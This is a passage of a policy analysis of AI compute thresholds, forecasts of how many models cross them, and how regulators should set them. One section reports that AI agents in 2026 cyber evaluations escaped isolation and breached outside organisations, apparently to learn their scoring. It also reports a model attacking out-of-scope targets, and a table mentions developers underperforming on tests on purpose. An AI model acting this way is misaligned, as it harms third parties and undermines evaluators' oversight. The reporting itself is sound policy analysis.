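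Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely should therefore favour no effect by only about 60–40.

The absolute difference in success rates can be estimated more precisely. From the published counts, it lies roughly between 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group and 7 in favour of the AI group. Subject experts and practised forecasters surveyed about the trial had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the sequence. That 15-point gap is well outside the range, as is the 22-point gap that Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial.

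The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed. They may still have been right that AI would roughly double the success rate, since their predicted ratio of 2.25 is within the trial's interval. The errors were not all in the same direction. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, but more than half of the people without AI managed it.

Even a modest multiplier can matter if the baseline is high. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. To estimate risk from the 1.4 multiplier, a regulator would need to know how many people attempt something dangerous and how often they succeed without AI, and the trial measured neither. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make real projects harder, while newer models and more practised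 users could make them easier. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

### Cyber assessments and the incidents of 2026

In cybersecurity, real incidents came within months of assessments that had already raised serious concern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that model as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below "Critical" in the company's safety policy. By May, the AI Security Institute had seen Claude Mythos Preview complete the institute's simulated attacks. These took place on undefended networks that the model could already access, so they couldn't show whether it would get into a real network.

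In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's report on the attack (August 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated, about 700 of which took part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

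The assessments were right that the best models had become capable attackers, but they were less useful for predicting how harm would come about. Capability thresholds for cyber are usually based on what a malicious person could do with the model's help, and these incidents didn't require a malicious person. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. The harm depended on whether the developer had isolated the agents properly and whether the agents kept to their task, which capability scores don't measure.

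Testing what models do unasked comes closer to measuring harm. In September, the AI Security Institute reported results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Nobody has yet shown that such rates predict incidents outside a simulation.

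The summer's incidents aren't a proper out-of-sample test of the earlier assessments, because a label such as "High" doesn't include a date or probability that could be scored, as a forecast such as "a 10% chance of a real break-in by August" would. Calculating an incident rate would also require a count of the comparable evaluations that went as planned.

The incidents strengthen one argument for compute thresholds. A capability threshold takes effect only after somebody has tested the model, and in these incidents the harm happened during testing. A compute threshold can apply before training starts, so it could require secure test environments before the first evaluation.

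### Harm from models far below the thresholds

Biological design tools, specialised models that predict or design molecules such as proteins, are the clearest gap in a general compute threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that these tools need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. A 10^25 FLOP threshold would then correspond to 10^23 FLOP for a biological design tool, which would have cost around $70,000 to train at the 2024 prices they use. They are unsure that compute thresholds make sense for these tools at all, because the quality of the training data matters much more than it does for general-purpose models, researchers have established hardly any scaling laws, and a great many laboratories could afford to train a tool above the threshold.

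The separate 10^23 threshold for biology in President Biden's order shows how hard it is to predict harm from compute. Hooker reports that one tool, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the threshold about sixfold by mid-2024, and that tools at or near it did not look clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. The threshold covered only models trained primarily on biological sequences, so a developer could be subject to the general threshold instead by keeping biological data below half of the total. Galactica-120B, a language model trained on scientific material, could work with biological sequences without counting as a biological model.

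Small general-purpose models raise a different problem, because some harms don't take much capability. Once a model is good enough for a fraud, more training compute adds little to the danger. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and faked images. Puri broke down past campaigns of each kind into the text, images and audio they needed, then measured the computing power needed to generate these with models of under 30 billion parameters. Consumer hardware could generate the content for nearly all of the campaigns. In studies that Puri cites, people recognised fakes made by small models only about 60% of the time, and a model with 7 billion parameters was as politically persuasive as many larger ones.

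The simulation measures the hardware a campaign needs, not whether the campaign would work, and Puri concedes that models of this size may not yet be good enough for all the campaigns. More convincingly, Puri also measured five ordinary uses of AI, including transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures, and found that each needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. Lowering a limit on computing power would therefore stop these ordinary uses before it stopped the campaigns. Puri's figures are mostly about running models, so they are more relevant to limits on access to chips than to the European training threshold, but lowering that threshold would cause much the same problem.

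*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference compute could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it, though a model at GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would make the rule depend on how each customer uses the model, which a regulator can't know in advance.

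Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* responds to the general worry about small models by arguing that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest ones. If so, a compute threshold suits dangers that no model has posed before. It does little about fraud, which the police and the courts have to deal with whatever the size of the model. The hard cases are dangers that first appear in a frontier model and then, after a year or two of better training methods, in a much smaller one.

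### Why nobody can fit harm to compute directly

There are almost no recorded cases of the catastrophes that motivate the thresholds, so there is too little data to test a threshold in the obvious way, by matching each recorded harm to a model and regressing harm on training compute. Koessler and colleagues note that this shortage of incident data is why risk estimates for frontier AI rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement.

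Suppose that each of 50 models above a threshold has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each of 200 models below it has a 0.1% chance. Compute would then separate the models very well, since those above the threshold are ten times as dangerous. Yet there is a 50% chance that no catastrophe occurs that year. If exactly one occurs, there is a 28% chance that a model below the threshold caused it, and the data would wrongly suggest that the models below the threshold are more dangerous.

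Several years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If 50 models run for a year without one, the annual risk per model could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. For comparison, British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. Showing with the same confidence that the annual risk per AI model is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe.

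Harms such as fraud are common enough to analyze statistically, but the records rarely identify the model used. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email fraud in 2023, with generative AI as one driver. The total doesn't show which losses depended on AI, let alone how much compute went into the model. Detection is also uneven. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can monitor it for misuse, but it has no log of what someone does with a downloaded model offline. Suppose criminals commit 10 frauds with large hosted models and 100 with small offline ones, and investigators trace half of the first group and 2% of the second. The record would then show five frauds involving large models and two involving small ones, even though criminals used small models in ten times as many frauds.

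Safeguards further distort the record of harm, because developers put the strongest ones on the models they consider most dangerous. If the safeguards work, recorded harm could stay flat or even fall as compute rises, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that compute is unrelated to danger.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, expect risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes to span a range too broad to show clearly where to set a threshold. They recommend building a margin of safety into thresholds. This is sensible, but the lack of data on such catastrophes also makes it hard to say how wide the margin should be.

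### Classifying a model as "High" without proof

Capability tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that fails might have succeeded with different instructions, better tools or more inference compute. Small trials with people have the same weakness. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues, earlier studies of how much AI helps novices had as few as 8 to 10 participants. If all ten novices in a trial fail a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

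Developers therefore sometimes apply a classification before they have proof. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out the "Critical" level for GPT-6 Astra and paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet tighter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On 1 September, it classified the model as "Critical" in *Path to Astra*.

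The reasoning is sound if a miss costs much more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, c the cost of unnecessary safeguards and L the net loss from leaving a dangerous model without them. Safeguards are worth applying when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, or

p > c / (c + L)

If L is 49 times c, the developer should act on any probability above 2%. A model with a 5% chance of having the capability would therefore get the "High" label, even though 19 out of 20 such models would not have the capability. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and less how likely that was. Without some estimate of likelihood, a developer can't tell whether a precaution is worth taking.

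The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues can't show that an earlier precaution was a mistake, either. Zhang, Knight and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to the stricter safety level it gave Claude Opus 4, one of the models that Hong's participants could use a few months later. Anthropic's trials concerned acquiring biological weapons, a stage that Hong's trial left out. Hong's result also doesn't rule out a substantial effect on laboratory work.

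A precautionary label is a poor forecast of harm and shouldn't be scored as one. Developers could make their judgements easier to check by publishing the probability behind each label. If they gave 40 models a 5% chance of having some capability, later tests with better tools should find it in about two of them. Finding it in ten would be strong evidence that the developers had been too confident that the models lacked it.

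## Forecasting how many models a threshold will cover

In spring 2025, two groups published forecasts, about five weeks apart, of how many models would exceed the European and American thresholds. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) started from the total compute that AI developers would have, while Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the largest single training run. Both relied on Epoch AI's database of models, so an error in it could affect both forecasts in the same direction.

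### From total compute to a count

Kumar and Manning project how much compute developers will use in a year and estimate how much of it will go to training rather than other uses, such as answering users. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes and count the models above each threshold.

A simplified version shows how compute turns into a number of models. Let M be the largest training run of the year and s its share of all training compute. Suppose that every order of magnitude of size below M contains the same number of models. The number of new models above a threshold θ is then about

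N = (1/s) × ln(M/θ)

In a hypothetical year, developers use 10^28 FLOP, put 40% of it into training and spend 15% of the training compute on the largest run. M is then 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the formula gives 12 new models above 10^26 FLOP and 27 above 10^25. If all compute quantities quadruple the next year, the counts rise to 21 and 37. Each quadrupling adds about nine models to the yearly count, so the running total grows faster every year. Kumar and Manning find the same pattern in their full forecasting model.

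The weakest step in these forecasts is inferring the number of models from the amount of compute. Compute limits how many models developers can train, but they may train fewer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, a company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It could have trained many models above 10^25 FLOP, trained a few very large ones, or used the compute for experiments and serving customers.

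### From the largest run to a count

Epoch AI calculates the compute used in the largest training run from the money spent on hardware, the computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. The biggest cluster at the start of 2025 cost about $3 billion. At $36,000 per H100, including its share of the servers and networking, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 100 days, the run uses about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This starting point is reasonable, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, the largest model known at the time, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

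In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the biggest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. These figures are hard to reconcile because the scenario is meant to continue the historical trend of spending growing about threefold a year, but going from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years takes growth of only about 2.3-fold a year. Part of the gap arose because Epoch AI first used about $300 billion, then lowered it after calculating that the training runs would need an unreasonable amount of electricity.

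Epoch AI next estimates the training compute of the year's other models relative to the largest one. It measures how far each model from 2010 to 2024 lay from the trend in training compute, then shifts the distribution of these distances so that its maximum matches the largest run. It adjusts the upper end to contain a chosen number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then draws a sample as large as the expected number of notable models that year and counts how many exceed the threshold. For example, if the largest run is 10^27 FLOP and 10 of a year's 70 models lie within a factor of ten of it, 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP.

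"Notable" models are, broadly, those that set a record on a benchmark, attracted many citations or users, cost a lot to train or mattered historically. The median scenario has 162 of them with known compute in 2030. The predicted counts depend on the shape of the distribution, and using the distribution from 2010 instead of 2017 can change them by up to a factor of two.

Epoch AI also ran a conservative scenario, in which the biggest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030, and an aggressive one, in which it costs $1 trillion. Staff judgement influenced both scenarios and the median forecast. Thirteen employees estimated two of the inputs, and Epoch AI chose one setting of the aggressive scenario to match an earlier staff forecast.

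### What they predicted

The table gives running totals. Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, and Epoch AI's ranges run from its conservative to its aggressive scenario.

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | Epoch AI, above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32–64 (median 45) | 3–11 (median 7) | about 10 |
| 2026 | 51–119 | 12–38 | about 30 (10–80) |
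| 2028 | 103–306 | 45–148 | between 80 and 235 |
| 2029 | forecast ends in 2028 | forecast ends in 2028 | 235 (61–528) |

The two methods agree fairly well, and Epoch AI's median for 2026 falls inside Kumar and Manning's interval. However, their ranges mean different things. Epoch AI assigned no probabilities to its scenarios. It published an 80% interval around each one, but these intervals cover only uncertainty in the inputs that all the scenarios share, such as the length of training runs. Someone who read the median scenario's 80% interval as an ordinary prediction interval would overlook the uncertainty about investment.

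### How the forecasters tested their methods

Kumar and Manning compared their method with 12 observed counts from 2020 to 2023, and all 12 fell inside the 90% intervals. Four of the counts were zero, and the method's interval for each ran from zero to zero. These four matches show only that the method doesn't produce models larger than the largest that existed.

If the other eight counts were independent and the intervals had exactly 90% coverage, all eight would fall inside 43% of the time. With true coverage of only 80%, this would still happen 17% of the time. Even eight overstates the number of independent checks, because the counts are cumulative. Kumar and Manning also estimated their parameters from data for 2017 to 2023, which includes the four years they were checking, so this is mostly a test of in-sample fit. It would have exposed a badly built model, but it provides little evidence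 about errors in a forecast for 2026.

Epoch AI fitted its forecasting model to data up to 2022 and predicted the number of new AI models in 2024 at four high compute thresholds. The predictions were off by 5 models on average. When Epoch AI used only data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. The second test was hard because its data ended before GPT-3 was released.

Whether an error of 5 models is large depends on the threshold. Epoch AI lists 17 models released in 2024 that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP, and 14 of them have a compute estimate. An error of 5 would be about a third of those 14, and an error of 8.5 would be more than half. The same list has no 2024 models at 10^26 FLOP, so a prediction of five would have been a serious overestimate. Averaging the error over four thresholds hides this difference.

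A forecaster in 2022 who expected no change would have done badly, though. No model exceeded 10^25 until GPT-4 in March 2023, so that forecaster would have predicted none for 2024 and missed all 14. The backtest suggests that Epoch AI's method captures real growth, but with errors large enough to matter to a regulator planning its staff.

The backtest covered only part of the published forecast's method. Epoch AI extended the past trend in training compute instead of calculating compute from investment, chip prices and running time. The forecasts from both starting dates were for 2024, so an unusual 2024 would affect both results. Because the results are average errors, they don't show how often the outcomes fell inside the 80% intervals.

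### Scoring the forecasts above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief*. Kumar and Manning had made their forecast two months earlier, and the count was already above the lower end of their interval for the end of the year. Unless Epoch AI removed models from its list, the year-end count could miss the interval only by exceeding its upper end.

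By release date, 12 of the 33 models belong to 2025, including Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta had announced but was still training. Extrapolating another 12 for the second half of the year would bring the total to 45, exactly Kumar and Manning's median. Their elaborate method therefore adds little over so short a period, since assuming that the second half of the year would match the first gives the same figure.

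The result depends on which models count. Epoch AI's total for mid-2025 is 33, including eight models that have no compute estimate but that it counts because of their quality and their developers' resources. Without those eight, the total is 25. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it thinks fell below the threshold but can't rule out, and including all of them would raise the total to 55. A total of 25 is below Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of the year, while 55 is well inside it.

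Variants of a model also complicate the count. Epoch AI's forecast counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, as one model. But Epoch's list of 33 models includes both GPT-4o and o1, although Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the forecast's rule would count the two as one model.

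Under Epoch AI's reading of the EU guidelines, a modified model counts as a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Hardly any variant could qualify when developers spent 1% of their compute on later training, but some will as reinforcement learning takes a larger share. The European Commission could then receive notifications for models that neither forecast was designed to count.

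Epoch AI's forecast also leaves out many models far below the frontier. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 were notable and had a compute estimate. A regulator using the forecast to plan for the 10^23 threshold would have expected about a quarter of the true number, even if every trend behind the forecast had held. At 10^25 the shortfall was probably much smaller in 2025, because nearly every model of that size was notable. The shortfall will grow as 10^25 becomes an ordinary amount of compute.

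Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2026 is 51 to 119 models. Going from 33 to 51 in 18 months would require one new model a month, half the pace of early 2025, while passing 119 would require almost five a month. Bertuzzi's April 2026 report that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold makes a count of at least 51 look likely. But nobody outside the companies and the Commission can check the forecast properly, because none of the closed models from 2026 in Costa's sample has a compute estimate.

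### Scoring the forecasts above 10^26 FLOP

The totals here are small enough that a single model can make a difference. Grok-3 is the clearest example. Epoch AI estimates that its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but if xAI made Grok 4 by training Grok-3 further, Epoch AI's rule would count the two as one model.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI labels it speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The American threshold of 10^26 is exactly in the middle of that range on a log scale. In Epoch AI's database, a "speculative" figure can be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, and an overestimate that large would mean the model is below both the American and the European thresholds.

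Two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute fall on opposite sides of the American threshold. Epoch AI worked backwards from the model's test scores and got 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. tmychow reports that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That would put GPT-4.5 at about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

These four models give a count between one and four for the end of 2025. Kumar and Manning's interval was 3 to 11, so the count could be just inside or just outside it. Reaching Epoch AI's median of about 10 would take at least six more models. Google's and OpenAI's best models of 2025 could account for some of them, since GPT-5 may have used anything up to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but six more seems unlikely. Epoch AI's median therefore seems to have been too high for 2025, and Kumar and Manning's median of 7 may have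 been too high as well.

Epoch AI had identified the likely source of such an error. Its early predictions for 10^26 depend heavily on the number of models close to the largest run, the input with the weakest historical trend. This input hardly matters for the 2030 forecast because the median scenario puts the frontier far above 10^26 by then, so a miss in 2025 is weaker evidence against that forecast than it may seem.

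The forecast for 10^27 FLOP is easier to check. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the first models above 10^27 appear about a year after the first above 10^26. Grok-3, the first above 10^26, came out in February 2025, so the first above 10^27 should have arrived in early 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had grown 4.6 times a year from Grok-3, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by then, ten times the known record.

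A developer may have trained a larger model in secret, but the largest training runs probably did grow more slowly, because chips were scarce and there were cheaper ways to improve performance. Transformer gives both as reasons for the pause. Epoch AI's conservative scenario may describe 2026 better than its median one, but it assumes that investment levels off, whereas spending on hardware kept rising.

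### Where the compute went

Total compute grew quickly, but the largest known training run did not get bigger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

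OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and running its products. That is close to the 40/60 split Kumar and Manning assumed, but R&D includes experiments as well as training finished models. OpenAI may also not be representative of everyone else who uses AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

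A stalled frontier changes the two methods' forecasts in opposite directions. In Epoch AI's method, a smaller largest run lowers the compute of every other model, so fewer models exceed a fixed threshold. In the simplified version of Kumar and Manning's method, total compute is fixed, so compute not used for the largest run goes to additional medium-sized models. In the invented example, halving the largest run from 6 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP raises the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP from 27 to 45.

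Which forecast is closer depends on what developers do with the compute they save. If they train more models, a regulator could have more to examine just when there seems to be little activity at the frontier. If they use it for experiments, for reinforcement learning on existing models or to serve customers, the count will grow slowly and both forecasts will be too high. A public count of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 would help settle this, and notifications to the Commission would be the natural source.

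### Counting from the largest run

The total number of models above a fixed threshold rises every year in both forecasts. A frontier-connected threshold moves with the largest training run so far. It might, for example, cover every model trained with compute within one order of magnitude of that run. Kumar and Manning predict that this version would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no clear upward trend.

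The simplified formula shows where the stability comes from. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, M/θ is always 10 and

N = ln(10)/s ≈ 2.3/s

The number of models now depends only on the largest run's share of total compute. A share of 15% gives about 15 models a year, however fast compute grows. A share of 30% gives fewer than 8, and a share of 7.5% gives 31. The forecast is stable because Kumar and Manning keep drawing the largest run's share from the same assumed range.

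The paper's results depend heavily on how it treats the size of the largest run. For 2024 it held that size fixed, and the median count was 31, about twice the figure for the later years.

Epoch AI expects fewer models near the frontier. Its median scenario has 11 notable models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. That number grows by 11% a year, which implies six or seven such models in 2025. The largest run uses about a fifth of all training compute in that scenario, and the simplified formula gives 11.5 models for that share. Much of the disagreement for 2030 is therefore about whether the largest run takes 15% or 20% of training compute.

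The share is hard to estimate from historical data. Epoch AI's conservative scenario uses the median since 2010, which is 3 notable models near the frontier a year, while its aggressive scenario has 56 in 2030. A forecast of 14 to 16 a year can therefore stay nearly constant and still be several times too high or too low.

The number of models by July 2025 is compatible with Kumar and Manning's figure of 14 to 16 for the whole year, but would also fit 8. A tenth of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. By July, six models released or announced in 2025, including Grok 4, had estimates at or above this level, and two of the six were almost exactly at it. Epoch AI's list has five more from 2025 without a compute figure. Depending on how many of the two borderline models and the five without figures are counted, the total for a little over half a year is between about 4 and 11.

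If the largest training run stops growing, as public information suggests it did after Grok 4, the threshold stops moving too. Other developers would then catch up, and the number of models each year within a factor of ten of the largest run would rise until someone trained a much larger model, then drop suddenly.

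## Setting and revising thresholds when forecasts are uncertain

Forecasts about AI models have been off several-fold on compute and by more than a year on timing. Regulators still have to set a threshold, and they should consider the likely size of the error when deciding how low to set it, how heavy to make the duties attached to it, and how soon to review both.

### A rule for choosing the number

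The following rule is an illustration and doesn't describe how any legislature chose its threshold. Economists call it the newsvendor rule, because a newspaper seller can also use it to decide how many copies to order before knowing the demand.

Suppose a dangerous capability appears in models trained with more than X FLOP. The regulator doesn't know X but has a forecast for it, and has to choose a threshold T. If T is above X, the models between them are dangerous and nobody examines them, which is under-coverage. If T is below X, the models between them are harmless but carry legal duties anyway, which is over-coverage. Let each order of magnitude of under-coverage cost c_u and each order of magnitude of over-coverage cost c_o. The expected cost is lowest when

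P(X < T) = c_o / (c_o + c_u)

Lowering T slightly helps if X is below T and wastes money if X is above T. Lowering T is worthwhile until the expected benefit equals the expected waste, which happens when c_u × P(X < T) = c_o × P(X > T).

Suppose the median forecast for X is 10^26 FLOP and missing dangerous models is nine times as bad as covering harmless ones. The right-hand side is then 1/10, so the best T is the 10th percentile of the forecast. If the error in log10(compute) is normal, the 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the median.

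- With a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, T is 10^(26 − 0.64) ≈ 10^25.4, or 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.
- With a standard deviation of 1, T is 10^(26 − 1.28) ≈ 10^24.7, or 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The median and the costs are the same in both cases, but the first threshold is above the EU's 10^25 and the second is below it. With the smaller error, setting T at the median has an expected cost of 2.0c_o, and setting it at the 10th percentile reduces that to 0.9c_o.

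The rule works only if the stated error is accurate. A regulator who believes the standard deviation is 0.5 when it is 1 will choose a threshold of 10^25.4 and face a 26% chance that X is lower, instead of the intended 10%. This mistake is likely because forecasters have often made their intervals too narrow.

Applying the same penalty to every order of magnitude makes sense if each one contains the same number of models. If each had 15 new models a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 would add about 10 models a year in the first case and 20 in the second. In practice, small models are more common than this assumes, so a very low threshold should carry a larger penalty, and the best threshold is somewhat higher.

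The example also treats X as fixed, although better training methods lower it every year. Suppose the compute needed for the capability falls about tenfold a year, with Epoch AI's 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, and the forecast for today has a standard deviation of 0.5. To still be at the 10th percentile after six months, a threshold has to start at about 10^24.8 FLOP. It has to start at 10^24.1 to last a year and at 10^22.5 to last two years. The two-year figure is below the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For a fixed level of danger, reviewing the threshold often is therefore far less burdensome than setting it low enough to make review unnecessary.

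### When uncertainty favours a higher number

Others argue that because nobody knows where danger begins, the law should impose light duties or cover only the very largest models. Cohere warns that compute thresholds may divert safety staff and money from near-term risks and concentrate scrutiny on models that are no more dangerous than those below the threshold. Raman and colleagues, by contrast, want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are limited.

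Under the newsvendor rule, more uncertainty can justify a higher or a lower threshold, depending on which mistake is worse. If covering harmless models is nine times as bad as missing dangerous ones, T belongs at the 90th percentile, so more uncertainty raises it, from 10^26.6 with the smaller forecast error to 10^27.3 with the larger one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, T stays at the median however uncertain the forecast is. The two sides disagree about which mistake is worse, and a better forecast of X wouldn't settle that.

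The case for a low threshold is strongest for harms that are large and irreversible. It weakens if other laws already deal with the harm, or if society can repair the damage and tighten the rules afterwards.

A shortage of staff can also make a high threshold the better choice. Suppose an authority can examine ten models a year. A low threshold covers 40 models, four of them dangerous, while a high one covers ten models, three of them dangerous. If the authority picks models at random, it can expect to find one dangerous model under the low threshold and three under the high one. But if it can rank the 40 models with a quick test, it may find all four. So a short-staffed authority needs a way to sort its notifications for a low threshold to be useful.

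Lighter duties lower the best threshold, although they are often proposed together with a higher one. If the duties cost a tenth as much, c_o falls to a tenth of its value and the best threshold drops from 10^25.4 to about 10^24.9. If they cost ten times as much, the best threshold rises to just above 10^26. This supports having two thresholds, a low one for notification and a higher one for expensive safeguards. The low threshold is justified only if the authority follows up a notification with a closer look when one is needed. If the authority only files the notification, catching a dangerous model achieves little.

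### What each design still has to predict

A regulator can avoid some forecasts by choosing a different kind of threshold, but every design relies on at least one.

| Design | What someone still has to predict | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute number | The compute at which the capability appears, for as long as the number is in force | Efficient new models match older, larger ones from below the line |
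| Indexed number | How fast that compute changes each year | Progress speeds up or slows down |
| Frontier-connected threshold | That the models of concern are among the largest | The best model is not among the largest, or nobody knows how large the largest is |
| Capability test | That scores predict harm, and that the test will still separate new models | Scores reach the maximum, or a developer underperforms on purpose |
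| Developer size or spending | That dangerous models come from rich companies | A well-funded start-up has no revenue yet |
| Several criteria combined | How far the criteria make the same mistakes | Too many misses or too many false alarms, depending on the combination |
| Rebuttable presumption | Whatever the first criterion predicts, and that the evidence in a rebuttal is sound | A dangerous model below the line never enters the procedure |

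An indexed threshold changes every year by a formula written into the law, so errors in the assumed rate compound. If the law divides the threshold by six each year and the true factor is three, the threshold is eight times too low after three years. If the true factor is ten, it is almost five times too high. Linking the index to a yearly measurement, such as the least compute used to match a named older model, would avoid guessing the rate, but it would depend on compute figures that companies often keep secret.

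Erben and colleagues prefer to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a particular capability level becomes harder as methods improve. Regulators then don't need to know how much compute a dangerous capability takes. The workload also stays stable, which suits an authority with a fixed staff. But a developer can't know before training whether its model will rank in the top 20, since that depends on other companies' plans. A published reference figure, updated on set dates, would solve most of that problem. Erben and colleagues concede that they would probably have given different recommendations a year earlier, before the spread of reasoning models, which is a reason to plan for revision.

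The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, published their study with five others on how to classify models. Among them, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, describe a capability test built on the method of Ruan and colleagues. It takes a model's scores on a basket of benchmarks, weights them by how much each contributes to the main patterns in the data, and compares the result with that of a reference model. In simplified form, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities if

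w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ≥ w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the model's scores, r₁, r₂ and so on are the reference model's scores, and the w's are the weights. Suppose there are four benchmarks with equal weights, on which the reference model scores 70, 50, 75 and 90, an average of 71. A new model that scores 80, 65, 90 and 60 averages 74 and counts as highly capable, even though it is much worse on the last test.

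Hobbhahn and colleagues would save effort by first excluding any model that does poorly on individual benchmarks. This is sensible for general ability, but it could exempt a specialized model that is poor at mathematics and very good at finding security flaws. They use GPT-4o as the reference model to illustrate the method, but leave the actual choice of reference to the authority. They also recommend updating the benchmarks, reference model and procedure every six months, and perhaps keeping some benchmarks private so that developers can't train on them.

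Six months looks about right. The study's suggested basket of benchmarks includes part of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified within months of the study's publication.

Another of the six studies, also from the Joint Research Centre, proposes adding tests for specific dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Because these tests are expensive, developers would run them only on models that had already passed a capability threshold or were meant for high-risk uses. A third proposal, summarised in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, is to count a model's users. This count is relevant to harms that grow with use, such as a flaw that affects millions of people, but it is a poor measure of the harm one attacker could do with a model.

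Company size is easier to check than either compute or capability. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier model developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A size test still covers a company whose best model uses less compute than its previous one, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.5. However, a revenue test would miss a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales. A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory, although *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper, considers investment an even less direct measure of capability than compute.

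Combining criteria changes the balance of errors. Suppose two criteria each miss 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 30% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. A law that covers only models meeting both criteria would miss 19% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 9% of harmless ones. A law that covers models meeting at least one would miss 1% and wrongly flag 51%. Real criteria share many of their mistakes, so the differences would be smaller.

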